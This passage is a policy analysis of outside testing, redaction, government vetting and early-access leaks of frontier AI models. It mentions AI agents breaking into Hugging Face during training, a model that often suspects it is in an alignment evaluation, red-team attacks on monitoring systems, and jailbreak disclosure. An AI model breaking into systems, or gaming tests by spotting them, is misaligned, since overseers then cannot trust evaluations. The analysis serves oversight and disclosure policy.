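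Goodfire's role is the least like an independent test. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it to contract work and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire's findings could still make the models safer, but they carry less weight as a check on OpenAI.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the four testers seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage a worried employee from saying much. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that testers can ask to speak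 to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

Von Arx's point about employees is more serious, because testers can't request records they don't know exist. Even a company may not know what its records contain. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company discovered the omission in August while assembling material for METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

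### Who can block or redact the report

Until this autumn, Anthropic could veto a METR review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under those terms, and Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted anything. In October, Anthropic gave up the veto for METR's embedded team but kept a right to make narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

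METR's next major report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

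A company's public claims can also differ from its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public statement in August with the private report that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. In the private report, it put its central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic used a factor of two as an early warning threshold, and METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed it, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low. Without access to the private report, METR would have had much less reason to question the public one.

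Members of the British Parliament wanted to see the missing evidence too. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's British office, refused to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted report in a letter titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day under the same title and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Sharing it confidentially would address most of the company's stated objection, since a committee that kept the report secret would not be helping rival developers. Anthropic would still have to trust the politicians and their staff not to leak it.

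OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted reports, according to 金融界's *OpenAI要把家底给外人看？* (2026), and Transluce can take disputes over redactions to the committee. This helps if managers try to hide a finding, but the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation's board, so it can't reassure someone who distrusts the whole organisation.

OpenAI can also ask testers to delay publication. A short delay makes sense when a report reveals a weakness that someone could exploit, as with an embargo on a software flaw, but less sense when a finding merely embarrasses the company. Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI rules out redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) also treats Apollo's right to explain its working conditions in public as essential. For instance, if OpenAI refuses to confirm what an employee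 told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal.

The ban on Transluce publishing about internal models is harder to defend. Developers use their newest models internally before anyone else does, so the ban covers the models the public knows least about. If Transluce found a serious problem in one, it could tell only OpenAI and its board.

### Who can end the access

SE Gyges argues that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it, so Amodei's comparison with the supervisors who work inside banks is misleading. A bank cannot remove its examiner for writing a harsh report. METR has criticised Anthropic publicly and kept its access, which is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism, but none of METR's reports so far has concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. Such a conclusion would put far more pressure on the arrangement.

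OpenAI's arrangements are also temporary. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027, though its details are undecided. A tester that hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism. A contract could weaken that incentive by fixing the term in advance, requiring the company to give notice before ending it early, and letting the tester publish the company's reasons for doing so.

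### Government institutes

AISI and its American counterpart CAISI do better on the first two tests. Taxpayers fund them, and they can run the same tests on many companies' models. OpenAI gave both institutes early access to o3 in 2025. A year later they examined Mythos Preview. Mosk reports that it solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises. No model could solve any of them a year earlier. It completed the institute's simulated 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network might have been much harder to attack. On CAISI's exploit-writing test, Mythos Preview also scored well above Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model.

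These results gave outsiders a reason to believe Anthropic's warnings about a model they couldn't try. AISI has also published findings that were awkward for both Anthropic and itself, including its report on the Mythos 5 tests that went wrong.

But governments have their own interests. They want AI companies to invest in their countries and may want to use the models themselves. Their access also depends largely on the companies' goodwill, since the June 2026 executive order in the United States left approval voluntary. A government institute can at least pass a secret finding to other parts of the state. That hasn't helped Byrne's committee, which is still asking for METR's report even though AISI works closely with Anthropic.

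### What a test before release can miss

Much of the danger may come before a model reaches outside testers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still training and testing them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded tester, but the timing of the break-in supports its argument.

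For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a fixed month, whether or not a launch was coming. Regular checks like this avoid the rush before a release. They can also cover models that a company uses for months and never sells.

Testing becomes less informative if a model can tell when it is being tested. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. This makes good behaviour harder to interpret, though it does not prove that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

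Testers learn little from a pass if a badly behaved model can recognise most tests and pass them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers think there is a 20% chance that a model would behave badly in real use, and that a well-behaved model always passes their tests. If a badly behaved model could not recognise a test, it might pass one time in ten, and a pass would lower the chance of bad behaviour to about 2%. If it recognised most tests and passed nine times in ten, a pass would lower the chance only to about 18%.

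According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed the tests. Running more tests of the same kind won't settle this. Records of ordinary internal use might settle it, and so might the models' written reasoning. OpenAI will let Transluce read that reasoning for a handful of models.

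A final test of the model also doesn't cover the people and software that monitor it. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They described their review as relatively lightweight, and they couldn't check the monitoring themselves because they had only Anthropic's internal report. Testers have attacked monitoring systems directly in separate three-week exercises, at Anthropic in the spring and at OpenAI in the autumn. METR's list of its work records new weaknesses in both.

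### Secrecy agreements

People outside these programmes also test models by looking for ways around their safeguards. Their dispute with developers over what they may publish is much simpler and harsher than the one over redactions. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay people who find ways to get help with biological or chemical weapons from a model, but only if the company has accepted them and they have signed a secrecy agreement. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing a weakness without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

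Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed is as easy to justify for AI models as for other software. Keeping it secret permanently protects the company's reputation at least as much as it protects the public. It can also leave other companies exposed, because a method that works on one model may work on several, and the agreements don't clearly allow the person who found it to warn those companies. Some researchers refuse to sign the agreements. They can then stay silent, try to reach someone they know at the company, or publish the method where attackers can also read it.

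Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude weaknesses of this kind from their disclosure programmes, or have no such programme. Google says that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a scheme built for ordinary software flaws doesn't suit them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some defences can block a whole class of attacks after being given a few examples. Both have a stake in the outcome, since Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper once reported a serious weakness to SpaceXAI and got only an automated reply.

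Anthropic already runs a more open scheme for reporting cybersecurity weaknesses in Fable 5, set up after the US government forced it to suspend the model. Anyone can report a weakness without signing a secrecy agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want similar terms for biological and chemical risks. Researchers would still have to keep dangerous answers and the exact wording of requests secret, but they could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and they could always report to governments.

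Developers currently grade the reports themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and each has a reason to play down serious weaknesses in its own product. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an outside body modelled on CERT/CC eventually do the grading and warn all affected companies at once. In July, researchers from several American universities released an early version of this system, a tool called FLARE-AI that sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's existing process. It will work only if developers respond to the reports.

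## Who chooses the recipients, and who is left out

Until June 2026, American AI developers decided for themselves which outsiders would get a model first. Then the US government stopped Anthropic from supplying two models to foreigners, and OpenAI launched its next model to only about 20 customers, with the government's approval. Critics faulted both companies and officials for choosing recipients without publishing clear rules. A third option is a public process with published criteria, but agreeing on them takes time, and a head start lasts only months.

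### June 2026

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking skill. The developer may then give the government the model for up to 30 days, and the two together choose the "trusted partners" that get it next. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out a mandatory licence.

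The order places the 30-day review before release to trusted partners, so the public gets the model third, after officials and partners. Press reports usually described the 30 days as a wait before public release, but the order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. According to the legal news site Mondaq, an earlier plan had allowed 90 days. If open-weight developers are four to seven months behind and keep working during the review, even 30 days could use up between a seventh and a quarter of the head start. The review would add no delay if officials tested the model while the developer was still running its own tests.

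Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week after the order. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sending sensitive technology abroad, to bar the company from supplying either model to any foreign national. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fable had been on sale for three days when Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it is hard to check customers' citizenship when anyone can buy the service.

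Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable's help with finding software flaws. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research on Fable. He found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

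On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three sizes, the strongest called Sol. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. Accounts differ on how much say officials had. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, reported that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. Officials had a veto if the AP story is right, but if OpenAI's wording is complete, the company chose the partners and then informed the government.

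OpenAI complied with the request but objected to it, saying it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from cyber defenders and many other people. Besides the most dangerous model, the restriction covered the middle one, Terra, which OpenAI rated as about level with the already public GPT-5.5 at half the price.

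Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said the government had allowed it to restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos first makes sense if the concern was that unvetted users could get past Fable's safeguards, since Anthropic had vetted the people using Mythos.

### The unpublished framework

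GPT-5.6 had the shortest wait. Axios reported that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*), and Quartz (2026) reported that public access to Sol began the next day. Fable 5 was available again by early August, after Anthropic worked with the government on its security. Mythos 5 has never had a general release.

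| Model | Restricted access | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 9 June, offline from 12 June, available again by early August |
| Claude Mythos 5 | From 9 June, offline from 12 June, back for a small group on 26 June | None |
| GPT-5.6 | From 26 June, for about 20 customers | 9 July |

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August, as the order required, but kept it secret. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies had gone to Washington on 4 August to review it. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller and open-source developers were mostly absent from such previews. In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish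 the framework, arguing that secrecy favoured the biggest companies. Developers that haven't read the rules have to guess at them when planning tests and launch dates.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one detail of the framework that did become public, an planned exemption for lower-cost open models. The exemption would spare small developers a review they might struggle to afford, but it would be hard to defend if a cheap open model became as good at hacking as Mythos Preview.

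The choice of trusted partners was no clearer. In September The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a place in the programme as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies did not understand the rules. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). A ban on sharing could end the early access that Britain's AISI has had to American models.

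There was no sign by early December that the White House had published the framework or a list of partners. The clearest public evidence that the government still had a role was in Anthropic's terms, under which the company and the government jointly review every new application for its highest security tier.

### Leaving it to developers

A developer knows its model better than anyone else and can act quickly. Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April, eight weeks before the executive order. The developer also holds the contracts and records it needs to supervise partners, and it can close an account the same day. Competition gives rejected applicants another chance. A security firm that Anthropic left out on 7 April could apply to OpenAI's programme a week later.

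Officials can also learn about a model without deciding who gets it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, pointed out that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had let the government test their models before release. It argued that such voluntary arrangements could protect the public without "holding frontier models hostage for political concessions".

The main objection to letting developers choose the recipients is that a company cannot tell which parts of a country's infrastructure are weakest, and it has customers to please. The Responsible Advanced Access proposal, published by Aspen Digital, notes that power grids, telephone networks, factories and banks all run on different equipment, and no single company knows all of it. A developer that picks partners case by case may miss a whole industry.

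Glasswing's launch left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect America's essential services. In April, CISA had no access to Mythos Preview, though the NSA was already using it, according to Axios reporting cited in Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration at the time, but there is no evidence that this was why CISA lacked access. Companies that already had large security teams got the model before CISA, the agency most useful to small defenders. CISA would have had to advise hospitals and water companies about a threat it could not examine itself.

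### Leaving it to the government

A government can know things that developers do not, such as which power companies foreign hackers have already broken into. It can compare every developer's models on the same test, and voters can remove it. The June order also assigned officials work that AI companies have little reason to do. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the most capable models where appropriate. The Treasury was to lead in forming a clearinghouse, where companies would voluntarily coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which to fix first. If the clearinghouse works, it could reduce the duplicate reports that have been swamping open-source maintainers.

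Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that fiercely criticized the June interventions, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and thinks the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It objects that officials acted without public rules or explicit authority from Congress.

The main objection to government selection as practised in 2026 is that it has no rules. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* had already described a pattern of case-by-case interventions. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the administration was "deciding company by company who gets access to the newest AI model".

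Secret selection also makes favouritism easy. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart, without telling anyone. Officials could also hold up one company's model and approve a rival's because the president's family had invested in the rival. There is no evidence that anything like these hypothetical cases has happened. But the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over military uses of AI. When the Commerce Department then restricted Anthropic's models, outsiders had no published standard for judging whether security was the only motive.

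Such decisions are also hard to challenge in court. Just Security argued that a mandatory licence would need authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop one without it. A company that complies with a request, however, has much less to sue over. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government had shown how it could use export controls against a developer, so its agreement is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

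Even under a fairer administration, the NSA would have a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computers as well as protecting American ones, so some flaws are more useful to it if they stay unrepaired. The United States already has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws that its agencies find, but the June order created no comparable process for deciding who gets a model that can find thousands of them.

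### Setting the rules in public

Published criteria would help both those who decide on access and those who apply for it. A company left out of a private programme cannot tell whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships", as the paper for Aspen Digital puts it. If the company knew the criteria, it could fix its security and apply again, or show that someone had misapplied them. A developer could point to the same criteria if a rejected customer accused it of favouring friends.

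BSA, the software trade association, argues that informal decisions will not keep up as more models gain these abilities. It accepts slightly different results for different models, as long as the process stays the same. Both proposals would publish only the rules of admission and keep technical secrets private, much as companies publish how they handle reports of software flaws but not the flaws themselves.

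Writing criteria for choosing recipients could take far longer than a 20-week head start. CERT/CC began coordinating reports of software flaws in 1988, and the international standard on how to disclose them did not appear until 2014. However, the criteria need to be written only once, with revisions as models improve. If a public body had them ready before the next large jump in ability, a developer could apply them to new applicants in days.

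Deciding who should write the selection rules is harder. Four Comcast employees wrote the Aspen Digital paper, the best-known critique of private gatekeeping, and BSA represents software companies. Each proposal would put companies like those behind it near the front of the queue for access. A public process could also end up favouring large firms, because volunteer maintainers and small water companies rarely have staff to send to consultations, but outsiders could at least see the bias and object to it.

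Published criteria would also do little for organisations that qualify but cannot afford to take part. The Comcast paper notes that finding flaws faster raises an infrastructure operator's short-term costs, because the operator has to repair those flaws sooner. It suggests that governments help with the cost, as some have for ordinary software flaws.

These three approaches can be combined, since one party can write the rules and another can apply them. Anthropic already publishes entry requirements, decides most applications itself and involves the government only for its highest tier. That seems better than having officials approve every customer for a general-purpose model. The process would be fairer if someone outside the company had a say in the requirements and rejected applicants could appeal to someone other than the developer.

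### What exclusion costs

Organisations without access still benefit when partners repair products they use. A water company that runs Windows gets Microsoft's repairs without joining any programme. But if the software that controls its pumps comes from a small manufacturer that also lacks access, nobody may be searching that code for flaws. The gaps in coverage are likely to be in specialised equipment, which is also slow to update. Anthropic's June expansion narrowed these gaps by adding power, water and health care organisations, but it came eight weeks after launch.

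Early access also distorts competition, especially when the restricted model is better at everything. GPT-5.6's first customers got a stronger general programming tool along with its security skills, though their thirteen-day head start was probably too short to matter much. The nine weeks that Glasswing's partners had with Mythos Preview before Fable's release could be enough for one software company to finish a product ahead of its rival. A security vendor might also win customers by advertising its access to the restricted model, and some would stay after its competitors caught up. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* calls the undefined criteria for trusted partners a significant competitive consideration.

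Foreign companies had the least chance to qualify in June, because the directive excluded people by nationality, regardless of their work. It would have applied to a French hospital, a Japanese carmaker and a Canadian engineer at an American bank. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, Kerry (2026) argued that the ban worked against the administration's own plan to export American AI, since many countries already wanted to depend less on American technology. Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, also linked American vetting to other countries' efforts to secure their own AI. A foreign company that cannot rely on an American model may switch to a Chinese open-weight model that is less capable but that Washington cannot shut down.

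Weak foreign software also endangers Americans. Mosk found an increase in published flaws among Glasswing's partners, but Chinese firms had no way to join and did not see that increase. Some of those firms make cheap internet routers sold in many countries, and criminals can take over a router in Ohio through a flaw that its Chinese manufacturer never found. Many people who maintain open-source software used by American companies also live abroad. There may be good reasons to deny a hostile state's companies a model that can write exploits, but sending them reports of flaws in their own products would carry less risk.

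Selection can also make partners less willing to criticise whoever selects them. A security company that depends on a restricted model has a reason to keep quiet about the model's failures, particularly if the developer can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion after a violation. This effect is hard to measure because withheld criticism leaves no record. There is some evidence against it. After its early use of Mythos Preview, Mozilla said that a skilled person could have found every flaw the model found, which did not help Anthropic's marketing. Developers face similar pressure when the government chooses the recipients. OpenAI publicly criticised the June process, but only while cooperating with it and expecting a wider launch within weeks.

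### The case for leaving people out

Small groups are easier to secure. Suppose each partner independently has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of letting an outsider in during the head start. The chance that at least one partner does so is about 18% with 20 partners, 40% with 50, and 87% with 200. The real risk per partner could be higher or lower, and it would probably be greater for a small utility than for a large software company.

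This is a good reason to limit the number of partners, but it does not settle which ones to admit. In a group of 50 made up mostly of technology companies, developers could replace some with makers of pump controllers and hospital equipment. The group might be somewhat less secure, but it would cover code that nobody else was searching. Developers can also help organisations without admitting them, by scanning their code and sending them only the results.

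Supporters of early access can also reply that waiting does harm. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from everyone until it could offer fair access, the flaws its partners repaired in the spring would have stayed open longer. The government needed 60 days to write its framework, more than two fifths of the 20 weeks before GLM-5.3's weights appeared. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month, so a 60-day delay would have postponed more than 900. The AIDS activists behind the parallel track likewise did not demand that everyone wait until there was enough of a drug for all.

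The same argument counts against long head starts. While a model like GPT-5.6 stays restricted, excluded defenders have to work with weaker models, as OpenAI complained. Early access for a few organisations is easiest to defend when they use the time to protect people outside the group and when others do not wait long for the model.

### Bills before Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

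Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, which would cover a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, while Anthropic released three versions of Fable in less than six months.

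Any of these bills would give the government explicit authority to do what it did in June with export controls. The Center for American Progress also wants officials to disclose any restriction they impose, and it wants developers to be able to challenge restrictions in court. It would consider letting Congress overrule one.

A regulator with the power to block a release could still clear a model for sale and let its developer choose the early partners in private, as Anthropic did in April. To change that, Congress would also have to require published criteria for early access, or tell the new regulator to write them.

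## How models and information leak through partners

Rules about who receives a model early do not stop recipients from passing on what they get. Insiders have leaked AI models, details of software flaws and the results of drug trials, some for money, some in protest and at least one out of enthusiasm. The chance of a leak grows with the number of partners and the length of their early access. Because punishment comes after the damage, the most useful precautions limit how much each partner holds and for how long.

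### Five things that can leak

| What leaks | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|
| Use of the model | Yes, by closing the account, but the outsider keeps any answers already received |
| Weights | No |
| Outputs | No, but the developer can stop anyone collecting more |
| Flaws found with the model | Only by getting a fix to everyone who uses the software |
| Knowledge of what the model can do | No |

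Outputs are valuable to rival developers, who can train their own models on them. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained a small Meta model on 52,000 examples, which they had generated with an OpenAI model for less than $500. They found that the resulting model, Alpaca, behaved much like OpenAI's in simple tests. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million tokens, 52,000 answers of 500 tokens each would cost $3,250. Training on those answers would not reproduce Mythos, because this method copies a model's style more easily than its skill. But a partner's records could include long examples of exploit writing, which the public version refuses to produce, and a rival with a strong model might learn a lot from them.

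A leak about what a model can do is usually the least harmful kind, because the developer intends to announce that information anyway. Anthropic lost control of it before Project Glasswing began. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fortune learned the model existed because a security lapse had left details in a publicly accessible database. Rivals could then see that a large jump in ability was possible, and curious outsiders knew there was something to look for.

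### LLaMA and Mistral

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, the company approved researchers case by case and let them download the weights, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion. On 3 March someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that Meta had been taking requests for only a week by then. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass it on to others, so Meta could not end the leak by shutting down one website.

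A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but defended the release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought the company had ended up "in the worst place of all", because any criminal who looked for the model could get it while the public still had no official access. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2023), Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked Meta how it had assessed the risk and what it had done to prevent abuse. The following month Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so it evidently did not regard the leak as a disaster.

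A model from the French company Mistral leaked in a similar way less than a year later. Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a strong unknown model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. To start working quickly with a few selected customers, Mistral had made the model by retraining Llama 2. The leaked copy was compressed to run on weaker computers, and another user soon produced an uncompressed version.

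Mensch did not ask for the files to be taken down. According to The Decoder, he joked that the person who posted them might consider crediting Mistral. He could take the leak lightly because the model was already old and the company had better ones on the way. The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a file came from, but Mensch did not say whether it had led him to the customer. If the file had been Mythos Preview, one careless employee would have ended the head start for every partner, and a watermark would only have helped Anthropic identify who was responsible.

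### Three hours of Sora

Testers can leak a hosted model by sharing their access to it. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who were testing Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, put up a web page that let anyone use it. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists*, reported that the artists felt OpenAI was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that artists liked the tool. They also complained that hundreds of testers were working without fair pay and that OpenAI wanted to approve every video before they showed it to anyone. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback.

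OpenAI shut the page off after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*. Nobody outside OpenAI had obtained the weights, and Goldman notes that a leak of the weights would have been far more damaging. But OpenAI paused access for all its early users, including the artists who had kept their word. This was a small loss for a video tool, but suspending every partner in a security programme would do far more harm.

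The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024) reports that the artists had agreed to keep confidential details secret and were who they claimed to be, so an identity check would not have stopped them. They leaked the model because of a grievance about the programme, and OpenAI could have reduced that grievance by paying them or letting them criticise the product.

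### Mythos Preview and the contractor

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, Bloomberg reported that outsiders had been using Mythos Preview since launch day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's systems, and said it had no sign of activity beyond that vendor or of any effect on its own systems. AFP, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), added that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models.

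The other details come from an unnamed person and documents described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). The person said a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model on 7 April and had used it regularly since. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group reportedly combined that member's access with information from a data breach at another company to find Mythos Preview. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

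The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little reason to doubt its access. How it got in and what it did are less certain. The group reportedly built simple websites, as Tech Brew noted, and avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. VKTR reported in late April that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether Anthropic had cut off access, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* mentions shared vendor accounts, which Anthropic has not confirmed either.

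If the account is right, choosing Glasswing's members more carefully would not have prevented the leak. The contractor was helping Anthropic evaluate models, and nothing suggests it was one of the organisations Anthropic had given access to find flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) called the case a failure of vendor security as much as of model governance. Because contractors can also leak a model, a developer that counts only its partners will underestimate how many people could do so.

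The case also shows that monitoring can miss an intruder whose requests are harmless. Software that looks for dangerous requests is unlikely to notice someone building a simple website. To catch that person, a developer has to check whether the account is being used by the person it approved, for instance by looking for logins from new places or at odd hours.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies had probably been able to use the model, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have gained access. A state could recruit a contractor, but hobbyists getting in through a friend on the inside is not evidence that a state had done so. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck pointed out to SiliconANGLE that Anthropic had in effect challenged outsiders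 with its publicity. A quieter launch might have attracted fewer of them, but it would also have given everyone else less warning.

### Microsoft's advance warnings

Early access to a model produces many flaw reports, and Microsoft has the longest experience of leaks from such reports. Its Active Protections Program (MAPP) tells security firms about flaws in Microsoft products shortly before the company publishes fixes. *Inside the MAPP program* (Van Horenbeeck, 2012) traces the program to a problem Microsoft noticed in 2008. Whenever the company released its monthly updates, attackers compared them with the old code to find the flaws that had been fixed. Makers of antivirus and similar products had to do the same work to learn what an attack would look like, and they were often hours or days behind the attackers.

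Microsoft therefore gives them a technical description of each flaw, instructions for detecting an attack and sometimes a harmless test file that triggers the flaw. When the update comes out, their products can already block attacks on customers who have not installed it. Many large customers are exposed at that point because they test an update against their own software before installing it. Partners are not allowed to release their protections before the update, presumably because an attacker could study the protections too.

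When partners fix flaws found by an AI model, the fixes give attackers the same kind of clue. MAPP addresses this by letting security firms prepare protections before a fix is released. Glasswing partners could likewise tell security firms about a serious flaw shortly before releasing the fix, but more people would know about the flaw while it was still open.

In March 2012 one of MAPP's members broke its promise. Microsoft released a fix on 13 March for a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the part of Windows that lets people control a computer remotely. Two days later it found public code that used the flaw to crash machines. Wee (2012) wrote in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* that the details appeared to match what Microsoft had sent to MAPP partners. Microsoft knew of no public code that could take control of a machine.

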